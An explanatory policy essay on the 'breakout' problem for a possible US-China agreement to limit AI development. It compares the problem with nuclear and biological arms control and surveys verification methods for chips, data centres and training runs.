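# The breakout problem in a US-China AI race: can an arms-control deal hold between nuclear powers?

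## The race, the proposed deals and what breakout means

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and several researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to limit how far and how fast they develop it. Such an agreement would face an old arms-control problem called breakout, in which one party leaves the agreement, or secretly violates it, and gains a decisive advantage before the other can respond. A decisive advantage here means a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on a rival, even one with nuclear weapons. The term breakout comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it meant quickly turning a civilian uranium programme to producing the material for a bomb. Breakout could be more dangerous with AI, because better AI speeds up the work of making still better AI, but it could also be less dangerous, since nobody has shown that a lead in AI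 would cancel a nuclear deterrent.

### Superintelligence and the value of a few months

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, though the leading AI companies say they are trying to build one. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

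The worry about small leads rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described the mechanism to Lawfare in August 2026. AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not yet handle the whole process of running experiments, analysing the results and training the next model. Once it does, research should go faster and produce AI systems that are better at research. Kokotajlo conceded that nobody knows how much faster it would go. He guesses that getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take between a few months and a year, and that ten times more compute would make the research go about three times faster.

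Some arithmetic shows why a lead of months might then matter. Suppose two countries are six months apart, and the leader's research runs ten times as fast once it automates AI research. In the six months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader does what would once have taken five years. The factor of ten is an assumption, but others have used it too. In a hypothetical from an OpenAI paper on international security, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Ten years at that rate would bring a century's worth of progress at the old rate, in a technology that directly affects whether submarines carrying nuclear missiles can stay hidden.

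The weak step in this reasoning is from AI research to military power. A country still has to build new sensors, test them at sea and install them, and faster progress in software does not make shipyards work faster. A lead in AI research could therefore be enormous and still take years to produce usable military capability. People who expect a decisive advantage within months are assuming that superintelligence would find a way around such delays, perhaps through cyberattacks, which do not depend on shipyards.

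### Where the two countries stand

Most estimates put the US lead over China at three to nine months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single scale, and American models have ranked highest on it since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Newer estimates vary around that average. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's previous flagship in a popular chatbot ranking while costing 40% less. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, cut his estimate of the gap from six to nine months down to three to five. But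 the commentator TheZvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's scale lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests steady progress rather than a leap. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, found in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 was significantly worse than the best recent models at cyber tasks. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, caused partly by tighter export controls.

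Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. These are differences in test scores, which do not convert neatly into time. On Epoch AI's scale, DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025, scored only 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month. But it also scored below a model OpenAI had released in April, more than seven months earlier.

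All of these comparisons use models that the companies have released. A breakout would depend on the laboratories' unreleased work, which no public measure covers.

The gap in compute looks wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 30 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from the same year. Both estimates are speculative, and OpenAI's GPT-5 would have taken only about four times as many operations as Qwen3-Max. American restrictions on selling high-end chips to China partly explain the compute gap. Chinese companies have made up ground by using their chips more efficiently, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). US federal agencies accuse six of these companies of training their models on American ones. If the agencies are right,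 China's progress depends partly on America's, and a slowdown in the United States would slow China too.

### Arms control between nuclear powers

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, hold or use. Verification is how each party checks that the others are complying, for instance through inspections, satellite images and exchanges of data. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and let each side make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

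Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear states can destroy the other with nuclear weapons even after being attacked first, so neither gains by starting a war. This ability to retaliate is called second-strike capability. States protect it mainly by making their weapons hard to find or hard to hit, in submarines, on mobile launchers and in hardened silos.

### Breakout time and the Iran deal

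The best-known attempt to write breakout into an agreement is the 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China. American officials defined Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Building a working bomb would take longer.) Before the deal, officials estimated breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted it to be at least a year.

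The length of that dash depends on how many centrifuges a country can run and how enriched the uranium it feeds into them already is. The deal cut both. Iran went from about 19,000 installed centrifuges to about 6,100, and could enrich uranium with only 5,060 of them. It got rid of roughly 98% of its low-enriched uranium and promised to hold no more than 300 kilograms. It also agreed to enrich no further than 3.67%, a level suited to power stations and far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. International inspectors monitored the declared sites. Iran could still have built a bomb, but the limits were meant to give other governments about a year to notice the attempt, argue over a response, and impose sanctions or, as a last resort, bomb the plants.

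President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. From 2019 Iran openly exceeded those limits one after another. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The calculation behind the one-year margin may have been sound, but it could not keep either government in the deal.

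For AI, breakout time is how long a violator would need to get from the permitted level of AI to the dangerous one. The response window is the time in which the other side can still detect the breakout and cancel its advantage. A deal is at risk when the violator can finish before the other side detects the breakout and acts. The analogy with Iran is limited because in AI, unlike in uranium enrichment, each improvement can speed up the next, so the last stretch may be the quickest. Iran also had no bomb in 2015, while the United States and China already own large stocks of AI chips and run some of the most capable models in the world.

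### Covert and open breakout

In a covert breakout, a government might sign an agreement, declare most of its chips and secretly keep the rest in an unmarked building, where a small team goes on training a military AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander works through such a case, where inspectors miss 1.5% of a country's chips. Inspection is the natural answer to this cheating, since the plan fails if somebody finds the building.

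In an open breakout, a state withdraws from the deal or simply stops complying, and develops AI as fast as it can. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare the example of a conflict over Taiwan in which the two governments stop letting each other see into their data centres, each assumes the other has started racing, and both race. Inspectors can report that they have lost access, but they can't restore it.

A state may even be able to leave a deal openly and legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found that they mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave, not the conditions under which the treaty has achieved its purpose. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.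 Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea still went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

He suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. He was thinking of a case where a country outside the agreement starts to catch up and the members need time to react. Four months seems short as a warning of a sprint by China or the United States. It is close to the lower end of Kokotajlo's guess for how long it would take to get from automated research to superintelligence, and a state that meant to sprint might not give notice.

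### Plan A and the alternatives

The most detailed proposal for a US-China deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. Its six authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. They present it as a year-by-year story and call it a recommendation, not a prediction, because the American government makes good choices throughout while other governments follow their own interests. In the story, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend the following years working on how to make more powerful AI safe, and superintelligence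 arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built under it. Rodriguez and Kokotajlo (2026) discuss the plan's chances in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The Plan A team gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

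Other designs limit different things. Finke assumes an agreement that caps the computing power used to train any one model, which is simpler but leaves room for progress through better data and algorithms. The AI Futures Project also sketches a Plan S, for "shut it all down", and in an online debate over the scenario one of its authors conceded to critics that Plan S might be better than Plan A. Without a deal with China, the US can race at full speed, slow down slightly while staying ahead, or slow China down by force or sabotage. Under the second option, a country that leads by six months can spend only a few of those months on safety, and Kokotajlo thinks that is probably not enough.

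## Why a small violation could decide an AI race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case against an AI treaty in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that two governments would take the dangers seriously only once they understood what superintelligence could do, and by then each would also see that falling a few months behind might mean staying behind for good. Each would want to race ahead and would fear that the other was about to. He concludes that if the race is close, breakout is too easy and any arms-control arrangement looks "extremely unstable", at least around the arrival of superintelligence.

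In this argument, a small violation decides the race only if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, that advantage comes within months, and the other side has no way to respond in time.

Aschenbrenner would rather see the United States and its allies build a lead of about two years, use part of it to work on safety, and offer China a deal once it is clear that China cannot win. The two countries are now only months apart, which is closer to the tight race in which he expects arms control to fail.

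### Fifty hidden warheads

Aschenbrenner supports the argument with a comparison to nuclear arms control. Cuts agreed in the 1980s were substantial but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither a crash programme by one of them nor a few bombs in a rogue state's hands could have overwhelmed the other side. If they had kept few or no weapons, a crash programme could have done so. He thinks disarmament during rapid technological change carries the same risk, and cites the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships after the First World War.

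The reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which he wrote with Morton Halperin, started from the premise that the nature of nuclear weapons might itself produce a war that neither superpower wanted (Gavin 2026, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*). Arms control should therefore make striking first less attractive, which does not always require fewer weapons.

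Schelling worked through this arithmetic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one of them. The attacker needs about 200 missiles if the country has 200, about 800 if it has 400, and about 2,400 if it has 800. Each full round of shots halves the number of survivors, so against N missiles the attacker needs roughly N × log₂(N/100). Doubling the defender's force therefore more than doubles the number of missiles the attacker needs. Schelling concluded that higher limits make it harder both to cheat by hiding missiles and to break the agreement openly and race.

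By the same formula, 50 hidden warheads would make no practical difference. Suppose two countries are each limited to 1,500 warheads, close to New START's 1,550, and every warhead is a separate target. One country secretly keeps another 50. If it attacks with everything it has, about 738 of the victim's warheads survive, compared with 750 had it not cheated. To bring the survivors down to 100, the attacker would need nearly 5,900 warheads, so it would have to hide about 4,400.

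Now suppose both countries have agreed to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The cheater then has 50 warheads, while the other country has none and cannot retaliate until it builds some.

Schelling himself said that this picture of a missile duel was too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races. The number of weapons also matters less than whether they would survive an attack. Schelling reckoned that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10% chance of surviving. Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, judge that 500 deployed weapons on each side would be enough to preserve mutual assured destruction. They also report George Lewis's argument that the balance would become unstable below that number unless states limit the spread of missile defences. Gavin faults Schelling and his colleagues for an often simplistic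 reading of the history of surprise attacks and arms races. The arithmetic helps us see what a cheater could gain, but we can't use it to predict whether a government would cheat.

In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), Schelling considered what would happen after nuclear disarmament. The former nuclear powers would still have experts who knew how to build the weapons, and enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator. In a crisis, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm. The outcome would depend on how many weapons each country could build and how soon. The first country to build a few might use them on its rivals' bomb factories or demand surrender, and would justify either as self-defence. Schelling expected "a nervous world" in which countries had hair-trigger plans to rebuild their weapons.

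Some advocates of disarmament cite the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons as a reason to eliminate them all. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, examines this idea, called "weaponless deterrence", in which a would-be cheater holds back because it expects the others to rearm too. This works if the others can rebuild before the cheater uses its head start, but the cheater could prevent that by using its first few bombs on their factories.

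### Which case an AI limit resembles

A world with an AI limit seems similar to a world without nuclear weapons. Nobody has superintelligence, and an agreement would aim to keep it that way for some years. Both countries would still have the chips, researchers and almost superintelligent models they need to start again, much as Schelling's disarmed powers would have plans to mobilise and rebuild their weapons.

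Hidden chips work much like hidden warheads here. In Scott Alexander's example, inspectors miss 1.5% of a country's chips. Those chips would hardly matter in an open race, where the rival uses all its own chips, but if the agreement has stopped advanced research everywhere else, they would be running the only such project in the world.

Schelling's remedy for missiles was to allow more of them. An AI agreement could do something similar by letting both countries continue their research in inspected data centres, as Plan A would until the mid-2030s. A hidden project would then have to overtake a much larger legal one. But this remedy has a drawback for AI that it doesn't have for missiles. A country can't use 1,500 warheads to build the next 4,400, but it can use AI systems as good as the best human researchers to develop superintelligence. Raising the permitted level makes a small hidden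 project less important, but it also brings everyone closer to the dangerous level and gives a violator better tools for reaching it.

The comparison with zero also leaves out the nuclear weapons that both countries would keep. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling wrote that cheating has greater consequences in a world with few arms, particularly when scientific progress is "rapid but jerky". His example was Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite, launched in 1957. He could explain the complacency of the American response only by a feeling that existing weapons gave so much security that no single achievement, or a change of a year or two in the schedule, could upset the balance. If nuclear arsenals would still protect their owners against a rival with superintelligence, a violation of an AI agreement would no more upset the balance than Sputnik did.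 If they would not, the situation would be close to the case of 50 warheads against none.

### Would the advantage be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, and had plenty of time to dig in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could give as large an advantage.

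That works for a lead of two or three years, which at ten times the normal speed would produce the 20-to-30-year advantage the coalition had over Iraq. A six-month lead would require progress at 40 to 60 times the normal speed, and building and testing would have to speed up as much. Aschenbrenner is more tentative about short leads, calling it "plausible" that mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. In that case he relies on other routes to victory, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces before the leader has built many new weapons.

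Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war is not evidence that a technological lead works against a country that does. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrents too, for example by finding submarines and improving missile defence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, includes the counterargument that even early superintelligence would struggle to do this, and that an attempt might leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

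People also mean different things by an advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", meant a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes of "robust military superiority", which is much less. The United States has had military superiority over many countries that it could not control. A breakout might likewise give one side military superiority but leave the other able to refuse its demands.

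An agreement can fail even if the advantage would not be decisive, because governments act on what they believe. If Beijing thinks an American superintelligence would neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it has a reason to cheat. Both governments would have less reason to panic over a hidden data centre if they trusted their deterrents.

### Would it come within months, and could the rival answer?

The value of a short lead depends on whether progress speeds up. Suppose two countries stop AI development at the same level, and one secretly restarts four months before the other. If the power of their AI doubles every eight months, the cheater's AI will stay about 1.4 times as powerful as its rival's, which is useful but hardly enough to conquer another country.

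If AI speeds up AI research, the first doubling might take eight months, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. After 15 months the cheater's AI would be 16 times as powerful as at the start. The rival, four months behind, would still be working on its second doubling, and the cheater's AI would be nearly five times as powerful as the rival's. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether real progress would follow such a curve or for how long. If each doubling took longer than the last, because the easy discoveries came first, the cheater's relative lead would shrink.

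If progress is gradual, the premise about speed is false and most of the argument fails. The rival has time to notice the violation, restart its own research and adapt its defences, so a lead of a few months never grows into a gap like the one Iraq faced. Cheating can still do harm if it goes on for many years, because the gains can accumulate.

A follower that quickly copies the leader's discoveries can counter even a large advantage that comes fast. Aschenbrenner himself thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms, or even the finished models. Some people object that the thieves would lack the practical knowledge to use what they took, but he replies that Chinese teams already know how to train large models and that somebody could explain the crucial recipe in an hour-long call.

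This is in tension with his claim about breakout. If secrets leak that easily, a country that breaks an agreement may only produce research that its rival soon obtains. He wants the laboratories to secure their secrets, which would make any lead last longer, including one gained by cheating.

Copying has limits, though. A spy has to know that a secret project exists before stealing from it, and Chinese companies could not train their models on the answers of an American system that nobody outside the project can use. The copy also needs chips to run on. And if the leader can do lasting damage in the first few weeks, for instance by disabling the rival's data centres, a copy that arrives in the third month is too late. Quick copying therefore protects the follower only when the leader needs time to turn better AI into power. Copying also gives the follower a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner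 worries that a country with a stolen model might take fewer precautions and reach superintelligence first.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A country can hide a large project for years, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Britain's draft had provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union left them out of the text they negotiated. At the end of 1971, shortly before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme.

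Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its former deputy director, Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that over about 20 years the Soviet Union built the largest and most advanced biological warfare establishment in the world. It stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made its decisions.

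An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but they did not get a detailed picture until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Even then the Soviet government chose to keep concealing the programme, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

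The treaty had been in force for more than 14 years when Pasechnik defected. A tenth of that time is longer than Kokotajlo's guess for the whole step from automated AI research to superintelligence. But the treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet programme shows that a major power will break an agreement on a huge scale if it expects to get away with it, but it is much weaker evidence of how a secret AI project would fare against inspectors who were looking for one.

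Suspicion also seems to have played a part. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose work the Federation of American Scientists summarises in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, call this "a horrendous mistake". The campaign may have strengthened the Soviets' belief that the Americans had never given up their own weapons, and so encouraged the Soviets to keep theirs. With AI, too, a government might cheat because it wrongly thinks the other side is cheating.

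The violation was huge, but it did not decide the Cold War. The United States had ended its offensive biological programme, so it had nothing to match the Soviet Union's hundreds of tons of anthrax, and it did not know about most of that stockpile. But it still had thousands of nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Since verification can never be completely certain, the physicist Allan Krass asked, in a book on the subject from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, how much evasion would be "militarily significant". That depends heavily on what else the victim has. A tiny AI project could be more significant than all that anthrax if it led to something that nuclear weapons could not deter.

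### Why inspection cannot stop an open breakout

Even if inspectors knew where every AI chip in both countries was and what it was doing, one government could openly leave the agreement and send them home. It would still have its data centres, researchers and models, so it could start that same day on work the agreement had prohibited.

Good inspection helps a little even here. It ensures that the country has no hidden head start, and it may reveal preparations, such as a new power supply for a data centre that is supposed to be shrinking. But a decision to leave may involve only a few people, and the equipment needed for a sprint is largely what the agreement already allowed.

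A country avoids openly leaving an arms-control agreement mostly because it expects the other to leave too. Schelling called this expectation the main sanction behind such an agreement. He was thinking of nuclear testing, which the United States and the Soviet Union had suspended without a signed agreement or any right to inspect each other. In 1961 the Soviet Union openly resumed its tests, and the United States resumed its own within weeks. Neither gained a decisive advantage, because both already had large arsenals and starting second was only a small disadvantage.

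An open breakout in AI at least gives the rival an immediate warning. In the accelerating example above, if the rival restarts two weeks later from the same position, the first country is only about 1.4 times ahead after 15 months, compared with nearly five times with a four-month secret head start. The gap would keep widening if progress kept accelerating, but the rival would have had more than a year to respond.

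This depends on both countries moving at the same speed, which they can't do at present. The United States has far more computing power, so China could match an American withdrawal on the same day and still expect to lose the race that followed. China's threat to start racing again therefore gives the United States little reason to stay in an agreement, however good the inspectors are.

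## What inspectors could verify and what inspection gives away

A covert AI project needs chips, a building to house them, a lot of electricity and people who know how to train models, and inspectors can look for all of these. They could count chips as they leave the factory, search for undeclared data centres, check what the chips in declared data centres are doing, and track research. The first two tasks mostly use existing methods. The last two are harder and require the inspected country to reveal more about itself.

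### Counting chips

Very few companies can design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and very few factories can make them. Inspectors at those factories could record the serial number of every new chip and track it to a data centre. Chips already sold are harder to find. Plan A would trace them through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this search would miss 1.5% of them, and Astral Codex Ten uses that estimate in its example of hidden chips.

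Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check that nobody moves them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing security cameras, if the host country lets them in. Chips might one day report their own location, which would save some visits, but that technology is at an early stage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that an owner could refuse to update the chips' software.

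Inspectors can't use customer records to locate chips that the recorded buyer no longer has. A June 2025 report from two American think tanks, CNAS and IAPS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. If the chips were H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 of them would need about four years to match the computation used to train Grok 4, and 100,000 would need about five months.

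### Finding data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the most powerful AI cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. A government can look for such sites without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists methods such as satellite images that show buildings and their heat, data on electricity use, customs records and rewards for whistleblowers.

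Satellite images are already good enough to correct what companies say about their building projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that activity on the ground, including at a site in Memphis, did not always match commercial announcements. But those researchers knew where to look, and a government that wanted to hide a data centre would avoid an obvious site and power line. According to the essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the Plan A team's worst case is a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

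Hiding a data centre of a given capability also gets easier each year. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt in AI clusters was growing by 34% a year. If that continues for five years, a cluster with Colossus's computing performance will need only about 70 megawatts.

An agreement can make the search easier by requiring both countries to keep all their AI chips at declared sites. Any large cluster elsewhere is then a violation, so inspectors who find one don't have to work out what it was for.

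### Checking what the chips are doing

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors need to tell training from inference, even though the same chips can do both. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

One verification design starts with network taps, which are devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a version in which the taps compute a hash, a short code calculated from data, for everything that enters or leaves. If anyone later changes the data, it no longer matches its hash. The owner keeps the data, and inspectors get the hashes but can't read the data from them alone.

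Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random, and the owner must load the data behind them into a computer with no outside connection. That computer repeats the work. If the owner declared that the chips were running an approved chatbot, the same questions should produce the same answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that several different computers repeat the calculation, so neither side has to rely on a single machine.

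Random checks work well against large violations. If inspectors check one record in 1,000, a cheater with 1,000 false records has a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.999^1,000), and one with 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. *Fides*, an open-source test program, simulates a device that slips a little secret training into otherwise honest work. One round of checks has about a 46% chance of catching it, and ten rounds have more than a 99.7% chance. The tests use artificial data traffic, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how a government would try to fool the taps.

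The taps are meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving the data centre unnoticed through the cables, but they would not prevent the training itself. Someone might try to send the results out in faint variations of the signal, which the hashes would miss, so the design includes a gateway that removes such variations. Guards would also have to search people for portable drives.

Tapping a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, because relatively little data crosses them. Far more data moves between the chips inside, and inspectors would probably have to introduce taps there in stages.

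Nobody has yet built the whole system. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), researchers at Oxford concluded that even on pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The Plan A team thinks the technology could be ready in one to two years. But Amodo Design, a hardware firm building prototypes for the plan, rated only four of the 17 engineering tasks involved as active, according to the summary in *Fides*. Most of the others had not started or were not on track. Being ready in one to two years therefore looks possible only with much more work than is happening now.

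### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and Abecassis work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft agreement they published with two colleagues in November 2025 would therefore halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto its decisions.

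The limits on training use the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

To get approval, a developer would have to hand over the training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and agree in writing. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. These are strict limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Grok 4 took about 500 times the maximum.

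Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of these chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. It would also give two weeks' notice before moving any of them. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

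The limit of 16 follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. They would need around 1,000 years to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A few privately held chips are therefore harmless unless someone finds a much better way to train AI.

That is why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval.

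Research is much harder to monitor than chips because it may involve only a few people and leaves nothing visible to satellites. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Approved training runs could also use only techniques on an official list, so finding a new technique would show inspectors that someone had been doing forbidden research. But this check would miss a covert project, which would not submit its training code for approval.

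Scher and colleagues acknowledge that several developments could defeat their plan. Algorithms sometimes improve in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once, and another such jump might come with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs far less computation. If an existing model were good enough to automate AI research, limits on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to control how people used the model.

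The paper also discusses the objection that breakout time would be too short, because a country that left the agreement would still have its chips. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The draft agreement keeps them so that people can go on using today's AI, in the hope that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules will make up for the shorter warning. That may be enough against a small country, but enforcing the rules against China or the United States would mean confronting a nuclear power.

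They judged that the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once. A year later, AI does a growing share of the work at the leading laboratories, so limits on training are closer to being insufficient.

### Plan A's monitoring and the privacy objection

Plan A would use network taps and repeated calculations to monitor nearly all chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware cost at single-digit billions of dollars. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. The chips and other hardware in Colossus alone cost an estimated $7 billion, so cost is unlikely to prevent this monitoring.

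Plan A takes the opposite approach to research from the MIRI draft. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations would stay private. This openness would make it hard for a laboratory to build a secret lead, and inspectors could compare what they find with the published account. A covert project could also read everything published, but it would have far fewer chips for putting that research to use.

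Many critics see Plan A as the beginning of mass surveillance. Scott Alexander lists "global panopticon" among their names for it, and rejects the charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Critics made a more careful version of the objection in the debate over *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong post. The US government can already force a company to hand over a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Under the plan, they argued, governments could get such data through the hardware itself. The plan would also ban the public release of powerful models' weights, so people could no longer run those models on their own machines, where no government can watch.

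Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. He also said the plan would still work without the ban, and even if people had many more AI conversations that companies didn't record.

He granted that the two governments might start with Plan A and later drop the privacy protections. This seems to me the hardest part of the objection to answer. The monitoring protects each government from cheating by the other, so if both decided to read their citizens' conversations, neither would have reason to complain.

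### What a chip count misses

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even a perfect count of chips would not tell a government how close its rival was to superintelligence. He says that chips, compute and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, and that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much. He is criticising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, but much of his criticism also applies to an arms-control agreement.

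His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials and financial markets in January 2025. It was much cheaper to develop than the leading American models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms.

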